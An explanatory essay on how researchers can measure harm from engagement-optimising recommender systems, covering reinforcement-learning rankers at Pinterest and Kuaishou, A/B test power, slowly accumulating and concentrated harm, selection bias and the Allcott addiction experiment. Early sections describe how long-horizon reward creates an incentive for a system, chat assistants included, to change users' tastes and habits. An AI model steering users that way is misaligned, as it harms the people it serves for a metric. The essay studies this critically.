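# Measuring how reinforcement learning systems harm the people who use them

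## How these systems learn from users, and what an effect on a person is

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest all use one, and similar software chooses which notifications a phone app sends. Operators usually train these systems on records of what users do, such as clicks, minutes watched and return visits. Some operators use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. Developers of chat assistants use the same method to train their models to give answers that people rate highly.

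If a system is rewarded for watch time, training favours anything that makes people watch longer. Someone may watch longer because the videos suit her better or because she has formed a habit she would rather not have, and the operator's logs look much the same either way. To find out whether the system harms its users, a researcher has to measure something beyond the logs and compare it with what would have happened under a different system.

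Even small effects can matter at the scale of these services. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has more than 400 million daily users, who each spend over two hours on it, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on how the company orders its videos.

### A feed as a learning problem

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), explains reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. She can swipe it away, and if she watches to the end, the next one starts. The *state* is the information the app has when it picks a video, in this case the list of videos she has watched and skipped. The *action* is the video it picks. The *reward* is the number the app gets back, such as the seconds she watches. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action.

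An engineer could write the policy by hand, for instance "play recent videos on the topic this user finishes most often". But the user may tire of that topic, and the app would have no data on what else she likes. With reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies only the reward and the general form of the policy. The algorithm then recommends videos, records how long the user watches, and adjusts the policy. It occasionally recommends a video it has little data on instead of its current best guess, because otherwise it would never find anything better.

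The algorithm aims at a sum of rewards over time, which engineers call the *value*:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything the user might do. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and the system is *myopic*. At γ = 0.75 the next reward counts in full, a reward one step later counts for 75%, and a reward ten steps later counts for about 6%.

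A made-up case with three steps shows the difference this makes. The app can open with a prank clip or with the first part of a serial. The user would watch the prank for 60 seconds and then lose interest. She would watch the serial for only 40 seconds at first, but would then want to know what happens next.

| First video | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
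| Prank clip | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 60 | 80.6 |
| Serial, part one | 40 s | 50 s | 60 s | 40 | 111.3 |

A myopic ranker plays the prank, while a long-horizon ranker plays the serial. The choice flips at γ = 0.4, where both are worth 69.6. The serial wins over the long horizon because it changes the user, making her want part two after she watches part one. She may be glad of that, but the sum would be the same for a video that left her anxious and checking for updates, as long as she watched for as many seconds. This is why researchers worry that long-horizon training creates an incentive to change users.

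### Two deployments

Pinterest, an image and video site, has published a fairly full account of a long-horizon ranker. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, describe how they trained one to raise reward over a whole session, meaning one continuous visit. Letting a half-trained policy experiment on real people would have given them bad feeds, so the team built a simulator out of a model it could already train in the ordinary way. That model had learned from 700 million sessions by more than 80 million users. For a given user and video it estimates the probability that the user will watch, watch for at least 10 seconds, save, hide, or leave. Training then runs like this:

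1. The simulator loads a real user's profile and recent history.
2. The policy picks a video.
3. The prediction model estimates each possible reaction, and any reaction that scores above a threshold (0.5, for example) counts as having happened.
4. The simulator adds the video and the reactions to the history, pays the policy its reward, and goes back to step 2 until the model predicts that the user leaves.

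The framework defines the reward as a weighted sum of the predicted reactions, rₜ = Σ cᵢ·P(reaction i), where the company sets the weights cᵢ. In the experiments, the team used only the predicted probability of a save, which they take as a sign of approval, and set the discount factor γ to 0.75.

The simulated user represents only a small part of a person. Its profile stays fixed for the session, and only its recent history changes. A policy can learn from it that users respond poorly to a third cooking video in a row. The policy cannot learn what happens to a user next month, or anything about the parts of a user's life that the prediction model does not predict. If longer sessions made people lose sleep, this training would not detect it.

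Pinterest then tested the policy on a live video platform with 40 million users, against a ranker that always picked the video with the highest immediate chance of a save. The number of videos watched rose by 8.85%, views of at least 10 seconds by 15.81%, saves by 3.69%, and sessions with ten or more interactions by 4.71%. Even among the logged measures, the largest increase was in something the policy was not trained for. Long views rose about four times as much as saves, the only action that earned a reward. The simulator had also forecast 2.5% fewer hides, the closest thing to a complaint in this data, but the published results of the live test do not include hides.

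*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou system that optimizes over a longer period, treating each pairing of a user with a video author as a relationship that may last months. The policy receives a reward of 1 each time the user clicks, watches for long enough to count, follows the author or sends a virtual gift. Its action is a weight that moves the author's items up or down the ranking. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, another of the company's apps, revenue rose by 38.64%, with a wide margin of error (roughly 13% to 60%).

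Kuaishou gave the system to 20% of users on its main short-video feed in November and December 2024. The gains there were far smaller: 0.131% in average watch time, 0.083% in daily time on the app, and 0.021% in weekly retention, the share of users who come back from week to week. Li and colleagues say that at this scale even 0.02% in retention is highly significant. *ConAlign* (2026), another paper about Kuaishou's recommender, also describes retention as "notoriously difficult to improve" and reports that most changes to a mature system either don't affect it or reduce it.

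For someone who spends two hours a day on the app, 0.083% of that time is six seconds. Over 400 million such people, it comes to about 660,000 hours a day, so an operator has good reason to care about an effect that no user could notice. Li and colleagues' claim that a 0.02% gain reflects "millions of additional active users" is hard to follow, since 0.02% of 400 million is 80,000.

Neither paper reports any measure of wellbeing, such as mood, sleep or whether users were glad of the extra time. Both claim gains in "user satisfaction", but Li and colleagues define it as session length, watch time and click rate, and they count time on the app and weekly retention as platform profits. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in diversity or fairness and took this as a sign that the system has no unwanted effects, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two kinds of metric. The companies may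 well hold other data, but the gap is typical of what they publish. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviewed confirmed deployments at firms such as Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that the evidence concerns business outcomes.

### Systems that do not look ahead

Many systems called reinforcement learning optimise only for the user's immediate response. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe one that runs on Pinterest's home feed. At each request, its policy chooses one of 49 settings for how heavily to weight two of the ranker's predictions, one about saves and the other about browsing among related items. The team sets γ to 0, which makes this a one-step problem, or *contextual bandit*, and states that it does not capture later engagement or retention. Matveev, Baikalov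 and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, similarly say that the training of two commercial recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, aligns them with an existing ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward.

Systems can also pursue retention without reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) did this at Pinterest with ordinary rankers. They identified actions that tend to precede a return to the site, and trained the rankers on a discounted sum of those actions later in the session. Anyone judging a system should therefore ask for its reward, discount factor and episode length, and not rely much on whether it is called reinforcement learning.

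A system that cannot plan ahead can still change people. A bandit algorithm is built on the assumption that each new state is independent of what the system showed before. Gilbert and colleagues point out in the white paper that such an algorithm cannot plan a manipulation that takes several steps, which is an advantage. But yesterday's feed may have changed the user's tastes. Any change affects what she clicks today, and the algorithm learns from those clicks as if her tastes had been that way all along.

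The same goes for any ranker that an operator retrains on its own logs. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) describes how the writer clicked on a YouTube topic he had not watched for months and saw much more of it in his feed the next day. The operator deploys a model, the model affects what people see and click, and hours or weeks later the operator trains the next model on the resulting data. The old model shapes more of that data when the operator waits longer to retrain.

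Chat assistants also fit this description, as *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) explains. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the user's next message changes the state. The reward can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which has its own problems. Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers supply the reward. The same paper warns that a conversation may influence a user long after it ends, so checking single replies will miss part of the effect.

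### Three kinds of feedback

The Berkeley group sorts the loops between a system and the world into three kinds. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues explain them with a thermostat in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022).

In *control feedback*, the system's action depends on the current reading, but the rule for choosing the action stays the same. A thermostat, for example, switches on the furnace when the room is cold. Similarly, a feed plays a football video after the user skips two cooking videos.

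*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A smart thermostat uses past temperatures to adjust its rule and heat more aggressively in winter. A feed's rule changes when its operator updates the policy on last week's clicks, so that skipping two videos now leads to a different video than before.

*Exogenous feedback* passes through parts of the world that the model leaves out. People in a warmer house dress differently, and their electricity bill changes. When a news recommender favours clicks, editors start to write clickbait headlines, although the model treats the supply of articles as unaffected by its recommendations. Changes in a user's sleep are also exogenous, unless the system receives data about them.

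These feedback loops need different studies. A one-week test of a frozen model can detect control feedback. Detecting behavioural feedback requires a test that spans several rounds of retraining, with each version learning from its own users. To detect exogenous feedback, researchers need data that the system does not collect, and often more time than the other two require. Lambert and colleagues add that designers can hardly predict exogenous feedback, and that the reward function will not include its harms.

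### One person, two feeds

An effect on a person is the difference between their outcomes under two alternatives. Suppose Dana uses a video app every evening, and for the next month the app could give her either of two feeds. Feed A ranks videos by their value over the session, and feed B ranks them only by the next reaction. If she would average 6.5 hours of sleep a night under feed A and 7 hours under feed B, the effect of feed A compared with feed B is half an hour less sleep a night.

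Statisticians call these two numbers her *potential outcomes* and write them Y(A) and Y(B). The *individual effect* of feed A on Dana is Y(A) − Y(B), or minus half an hour. Feed B is the *baseline*, the alternative we compare feed A with.

The size of an effect depends on the baseline. If Dana would sleep 7.5 hours with no app, then she sleeps half an hour less with feed B and a full hour less with feed A. Comparing the two feeds would show only the half-hour difference between them. Pinterest's 15.81% comes from this kind of comparison, because the baseline was another ranker designed to increase saves. If the company had also measured sleep and found no difference, both rankers could still have been keeping people up.

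The deeper difficulty is that Dana lives through the month only once, so nobody can record her potential outcome under the feed she didn't get. Her sleep last month is a poor substitute, because she may have had exams then. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues found that Pinterest users came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. They rightly call the finding observational, because someone who likes the site will both stay longer and return sooner, even if the long stay has no effect.

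*Randomisation* gets around this for groups. A researcher assigns many users to feed A or feed B at random. The assignment doesn't depend on who sleeps badly or who loves the app, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, even in things that nobody measured. The average sleep of the people on feed A estimates the average of Y(A) over everyone in the study, and the average sleep of the people on feed B estimates the average of Y(B). The difference between them estimates the *average effect*, E[Y(A) − Y(B)]. Luck matters less as the groups grow, and a confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. This reasoning assumes that Dana's sleep depends only on her own feed, which can fail if her friends send her videos from theirs.

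Operators run this experiment as an *A/B test*. Zhou and colleagues split Pinterest's users at random between the existing home feed and three new policies, and ran each version on 1% of traffic for two weeks. In the *ConAlign* test, Kuaishou first gave both groups the same system for seven days to confirm that they were comparable. Large samples make tiny effects detectable. Using 5% of Kuaishou's traffic for one week, *SWIM* reported a retention gain of 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. A university study of a few thousand volunteers could not match that precision. The same design would work for sleep or mood if someone collected the data from both groups.

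However, the same average can result from very different effects on people. Kuaishou's six extra seconds a day could mean six seconds for everybody, or an extra hour for one person in 600 and no change for the rest.

Pinterest ran into a mild version of this problem. Wang and colleagues taught the home-feed ranker to avoid items that people open and abandon within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention began to fall among less active users. The team saw this only because it split the results by type of user. It then cut the threshold for those users to half a second, and in the next test their numbers rose along with everyone else's. But split results are still averages over smaller groups. Dana's half hour can't be measured this way, because she never spent that month on the other feed.

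## Why ordinary monitoring misses the harm

An operator usually tests a change to its feed for a week or two and judges it by the averages of a few logged numbers. Such a test could miss Dana's lost half hour of sleep, since the logs don't record sleep. It's also possible that few other users react as she does, that the loss builds up over months, and that she already slept badly before she opened the app.

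### Harm concentrated in a few people

Suppose a new feed harms 2% of users badly and helps everyone else a little. Researchers often express such changes in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Someone in the middle of a wellbeing scale who loses 1 SD ends up below about 84% of people. If the 2% lose 1 SD and the other 98% gain 0.05, the average effect is:

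0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × 0.05 = +0.029

The average goes up, so the test looks like a success, although 20,000 people in every million are much worse off.

If the other 98% feel no effect at all, the average is −0.02. That has the right sign, but it is hard to tell apart from luck. The number of people a test needs in each of its two groups is roughly:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the average effect the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's *power*). With σ = 1, the formula gives about 15.7/δ², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

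| People in the test | Average effect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | −0.02 SD | about 39,200 |
| The heaviest-using tenth, if all the harmed are in it | −0.2 SD | about 390 |
| Only the harmed | −1 SD | about 16 |

The largest of these tests has nearly 800 harmed people in each group, but the other 38,400 dilute the effect. Sixteen harmed people per group would be enough if the operator could identify them, but nobody can observe the system's effect on an individual. Counting the people at the bottom of the scale takes even more people. If the harmed start out like everyone else, the share of users more than 2 SD below the old average rises from 2.28% to 2.55%, and detecting that takes about 50,000 per group. All these figures also assume that the two groups don't affect each other, directly or through an algorithm that learns from both.

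An analyst can recognise concentrated harm when the average effect is near zero but some groups improve while others get worse. The analyst should name the groups before the test, since about one in twenty comparisons will look significant even if the feed has no effect.

Opinion surveys can hide a harmed minority in the same way. Meta's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) stressed that most teenage girls with body-image issues thought Instagram had helped or made no difference. But one in three teen girls in the company's internal surveys said it made their body-image issues worse, and 20% said better, according to *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a post on psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. The girls may be mistaken about Instagram's effect on them, but a third of them could be worse off even if most are not.

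### Harm that builds up slowly

Suppose a feed lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.01 SD a week. After a two-week test the difference is 0.02 SD, which again takes about 39,200 people per group to detect. If the loss accumulates evenly, it reaches about 1 SD after two years, and fifteen or sixteen people per group would be enough to detect it.

The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found a real example when they studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges. The Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a digest of the annual wellbeing report of that name, gives their results. On average, Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 SD (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.150). The effect started at zero and grew to around 0.13 SD after five semesters.

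That is 0.001 SD a week if it is spread evenly over two and a half years. A two-week test would have to detect a difference of 0.002 SD, which would require about 3.9 million people per group. Kuaishou has enough users for this, but it would have to survey nearly eight million of them about how they feel.

Harm may not build up at a steady rate. People may get used to a feed, so the effect levels off, and some effects are strongest in the first few days because the feed is new. Plotting the difference between the randomised groups week by week shows how the effect changes. If the line is still moving away from zero when the test ends, the test was too short. Comparing long-standing users with new ones is a poor substitute, because the people the app made miserable may have left.

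### People who were unhappy already

Distressed people may look for distressing content, and a ranker that learns from their clicks will then supply more of it. Someone who finds distressed users watching distressing videos can't tell from that alone whether the distress or the videos came first.

An internal Meta study, which Reuters described in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), has this problem. Over the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the posts those teenagers saw over three months, looking for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that judge body types or prominently display body parts. Instagram's rules allow such posts.

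According to the longer version of the story in the Deccan Chronicle, this content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad were shown, compared with 3.3% for the others. Provocative posts in general, including ones about risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% for the first group and 13.6% for the others.

The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, because teenagers who felt bad might be seeking out the material. Meta's spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He did not raise the causation argument, though Meta had said in 2021 that its earlier research, some of which relied on only 40 teenagers, had not measured causal relationships. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and pointed out that much of what people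 see comes from the feed and not from search.

Even if the teenagers were distressed before they used Instagram, the feed may still have harmed them. A girl who feels bad about her body may pause over a post about dieting. The ranker counts the pause as interest and shows her five more, and she feels worse. The study can't show how often this happens. It also reveals little about how the same teenagers feel on days without Instagram, because its question was about how they felt after using it.

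Selection will affect newer data too. In December 2026 Instagram introduced an algorithm opt-out for American teenagers as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). The teenagers who use it will probably already differ from the rest. Some will already worry about their habits, and others will have strict parents, so if they sleep better than their classmates next year, the opt-out may not be the reason.

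A gap that existed before the exposure began is the sign of selection. Researchers can use surveys from several dates to check whether heavy use tends to come before or after low mood, but they disagree about the answer. In a *Nature* critique of Haidt's work, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) wrote that where associations over time appear, they suggest that young people with existing problems use the platforms more, or differently. *After Babel* cites a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and depression. It also cites research in which earlier symptoms did not predict later use, and acknowledges that some studies find associations in both directions.

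Even if we knew that a girl's phone use rose before she became depressed, that wouldn't show that the phone caused her depression. A girl who loses her friends in autumn may turn to her phone at once and become depressed by spring without the phone contributing to it.

A better method is to change people's exposure and measure the effect. Meta tried this in 2020 with Project Mercury, a study of people who deactivated Facebook. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed (The National, 2025).

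People who quit Facebook know that they have quit, so part of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better. The study also compares using Facebook with not using it at all, so even a flawless version couldn't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of everything else on the site.

### What the logs leave out

An operator can know to the second how long Dana watches, but not how she sleeps, how she gets on with her sister or whether she is ill. Krauth (2022) notes in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* that even happiness can be observed only through indirect measures such as clicks and ratings. The system may have changed those too. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose sensors point only at the road surface, which leaves pedestrians responsible for their own safety. Similarly, a feed that records only taps and viewing time leaves users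 to protect their own sleep.

Logs contain some evidence of harm. Timestamps can show that Dana was scrolling at 3 a.m., but not that she lay awake after closing the app at midnight. Records of what she saw are useful only if someone has labelled the content. Meta's existing tools for detecting rule violations missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts in the body-image study.

Some gaps in monitoring may be deliberate. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its impact on teenagers' health, according to unredacted court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Readers should be wary of a launch report whose measures all come from the app itself.

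Researchers outside the companies can ask people about sleep and mood, but they often have to ask them how much they use the app too, and people are bad at estimating this. In *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month, on a scale from "never" to "constantly", and compared the answers with data files that the participants had requested from TikTok.

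The answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of videos in the files and 0.65 with the number of sessions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is fairly good for a single question, but of two people who both answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and the other 19,526. A study that relied on this question could easily miss a small group of extreme users.

Asking users how many hours they spend doesn't help. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Parry and others that puts the average correlation between self-reported and logged media use at 0.38. If the errors in self-reports are unrelated to mood, the measured correlation between use and mood will be only 0.38 times the true one, so a true correlation of −0.20 would show up as about −0.08. The share of variation in mood that use explains, which is the square of the correlation, would appear to be 0.6% instead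 of 4%.

Errors in self-reported use can also create an apparent link between use and harm. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared questionnaires with phone tracking for 495 adolescents from a large American study of adolescent development. Average social media use was similar on both measures, at 1.44 hours a day on a question about the past year and 1.64 hours on the tracker. But only the questionnaire answers correlated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and depression. Perhaps unhappy teenagers remember their use differently. An analyst should therefore check whether a result holds when logged use replaces the questionnaire.

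Few people agree to hand over logged data. Griffiths and colleagues cite compliance rates of 13% to 35%, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. The total amount of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. In their sample, eating-disorder symptoms had practically no correlation with the number of videos (−0.01), whereas Meta's researchers found a threefold difference in the kind of posts that troubled teenagers saw. Neither study shows causation, and 103 volunteers is a small sample, but together they suggest that researchers should record what people see as well as how long they spend.

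### Are the effects just small?

People could use these obstacles as an excuse never to accept a reassuring result, but if many studies find a tiny effect, the effect may really be tiny.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the best-known version of this case in 2019, using surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers who use such surveys must choose which questions measure wellbeing, which technologies to include and whether to adjust for family background. Orben identified more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices for the British survey alone. She ran 20,004 of them, along with the combinations for two American surveys, and reported the full range of results.

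Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In *Improving Transparency*, her thesis chapter on the work, Orben considers this probably too small to warrant a change in policy. Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes* reports that the link between technology use and wellbeing was about as strong as the link between regularly eating potatoes and wellbeing, while the link with bullying was 4.3 times more negative.

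Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm*. Haidt and his co-author Zachary Rausch have since argued that studies with null results "blend" things researchers should keep apart, such as email with social media, or adults with teenage girls. After Babel highlights a 2019 study by Kelly and others of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Symptoms that met the threshold for depression were roughly twice as common among teenagers with at least five hours of daily use as among those with under an hour, and for girls the ratio was 2.65. The data came from the Millennium Cohort Study, the same British survey Orben used.

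So the same survey can yield both a trivial percentage and a doubled risk. In the earlier example, 2% of people lose 1 SD, and all of them are in the top tenth by usage. Being in that tenth would explain only about 0.35% of the variation in wellbeing. A figure like 0.4% could reflect either a slight loss for nearly everyone or a severe loss for a few, so I don't think Orben's conclusion about policy follows from it.

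Nor does the doubled risk show that social media caused the depression, for the reasons already given about selection.

Blending social media with other technology weakens the measured association with wellbeing. In Orben's own results for the larger American survey, the typical association was −0.005 SDs of wellbeing per SD of use for all technology and −0.031 for social media. In the British survey, the figures were −0.032 and −0.056, so all of these associations are small. Platforms may also differ. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram and TikTok* (Dolan, 2026) covers a survey in which American teenagers on TikTok and Instagram reported much more sleep disruption and negative comparison than those on YouTube. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject the charge of blending made against a later study of theirs. They say it misunderstands their work and that they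 did not report results for all years combined.

Adjusting for family background matters even more. It shrank the typical British association from −0.068 to −0.005. One adjustment is for how close teenagers are to their parents. This removes a false effect if teenagers use their phones more because they aren't close to their parents, but it removes part of a real effect if phone use creates the distance. A survey taken at a single time can't show which is happening.

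Experiments are more informative here. After Babel cites Burnell and others' 2025 meta-analysis of 32 trials, which found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. This is decent evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole link. However, most of the trials lasted only a week or two, and because they compared less use with normal use, they can't show what a particular ranking algorithm does.

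A trial to distinguish between the two readings would recruit only heavy users, measure their exposure from logs, and follow their mood and sleep for months under two different feeds. If the harm is concentrated as in the example, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect the 0.2 SD difference. If the true difference is zero, the confidence interval would extend about 0.14 SD on either side of the estimate, which would normally rule out a 0.2 SD effect. The trial would not rule out severe harm to a much smaller group.

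Researchers could run something close to this cheaply by using Instagram's opt-out. They would prompt a random half of a group of heavy users to switch the algorithm off, and compare everyone who got the prompt with everyone who didn't, regardless of who switched. This avoids selection bias, but it needs more people because some users will ignore the prompt. If it persuades only a quarter of them, the difference between the groups shrinks to a quarter of what it would be if everyone switched, and the trial needs sixteen times as many people, or about 6,300 per group.

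## Defining the harm and choosing what to measure

"This feed is bad for people" is too vague to test. A researcher has to write down the outcome, the baseline, the period, and whose judgement decides that a change counts as harm. For Dana's app the claim might be: "Over three months, adults who use the app for two hours a day sleep less under feed A than they would under feed B, and they consider this a bad trade."

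Who judges the harm can change the answer as much as the choice of baseline or period. Dana might think a serial she loves is worth half an hour, and her doctor might disagree.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made these choices explicit in an audit of Twitter. It compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first, and asked users to judge the posts. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Engagement figures could not have shown this, because the algorithm picks what people engage with.

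### Why engagement can rise while the user loses

Suppose a party guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a feed in the same way. The user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the platform tries to make her happy but observes only her behavior.

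The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this *moreishness*.

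She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she is done, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here is a made-up case with W = 1 and v = 1.5:

| Feed | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
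|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (q = 0.9, p ≈ 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen sessions by 40%. One makes her visit worth 40% more and the other makes it worth 80% less, but an A/B test that measured session length would score them the same. If the operator raises p any further, the net value of a visit becomes negative for her, and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The operator would see session length rise steadily until she deleted her account.

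Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when no content strongly tempts people to keep watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model assumes that the user can predict what a visit will be worth and that her tastes stay fixed. It also treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones. This is reasonable for someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. and hates it, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an evening of comedy and later feels she ought to have worked.

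### Asking people, or guessing what they would say

Many platforms ask users how satisfied they are, but they get far fewer answers than clicks. Questions about single posts also don't measure whether a user saw too many of them. Dana could rate each of her fourteen videos as worth watching and still think that fourteen were too many.

Measuring satisfaction also misses some effects. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts they agreed with. If a study measured only users' satisfaction, this ranking would look like an improvement.

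Questions about whole sessions work better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. However, this check can miss harm. In the feed with p = 0.8, their formulas give an average net value of about 4.4 for a session of 30 items and −0.3 for a session of 10, because very long sessions mostly happen when she stays interested for a long time. Longer sessions therefore look better, even though the average visit is worth 1 instead of 5. Comparing average answers between randomised groups avoids this problem.

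A researcher can also measure regret by asking people how long they wanted to spend and comparing their answers with the logs. In the model the difference is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness directly. But regret is a poor target, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret. Suppose a new feed raises the value of each item from 1.5 to 1.7 but hooks a user half the time. She now watches one item too many, but her visit is worth 6 instead of 5.

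Some engineers try to infer satisfaction without asking users. *MTRec* (2025) addresses the case of a user who clicks on an attractive headline but dislikes the article. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from people's behaviour, the reward they seem to be pursuing. This inferred "mental reward" then helps train the recommender.

The team had no record of users' real satisfaction to check this against, so it looked for indirect signs. For example, the inferred reward fell over the first ten steps, which is consistent with users getting tired. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Viewing time rose by about 7%, and the team concluded that the recommendations had improved.

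Longer viewing time doesn't show that users were happier, because it would rise if the videos got better but also if they got harder to stop watching. The method also assumes that users act to maximise their total mental reward, which contradicts the two-selves model. If Dana keeps watching when she would rather sleep, the method will tend to count her compulsion as satisfaction. *MTRec* may well have made people happier, but finding out would have required at least a short survey of random users in both groups.

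### Separating habit from self-control problems

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an experiment to measure unwanted use. They define addiction as *habit formation*, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with a *self-control problem*, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. Habit alone needn't be bad, since people also form habits they are glad to have.

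The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with 1,933 American adults. An app on their Android phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent 153 minutes a day on these. The economists randomised two treatments independently.

The first was a bonus that offered about a quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%) during the payments. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests habit formation, because without it use should have gone back to normal when the payments stopped.

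The second treatment let about 60% of participants set daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Someone who always stops when she plans to wouldn't need such limits. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks, and 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, which shows that people were only partly aware of the problem.

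To combine these results, the economists fitted a model in which a stock of habit s grows with use x and fades over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a larger stock makes use more attractive. In the moment, people also choose as if each unit of use were worth γ (the temptation) more than they had judged in advance. Setting γ to zero lowers use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The figure depends on assumptions such as linear demand, but it is conservative in treating the limits as removing all temptation, since many participants could postpone them.

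Few people were close to the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

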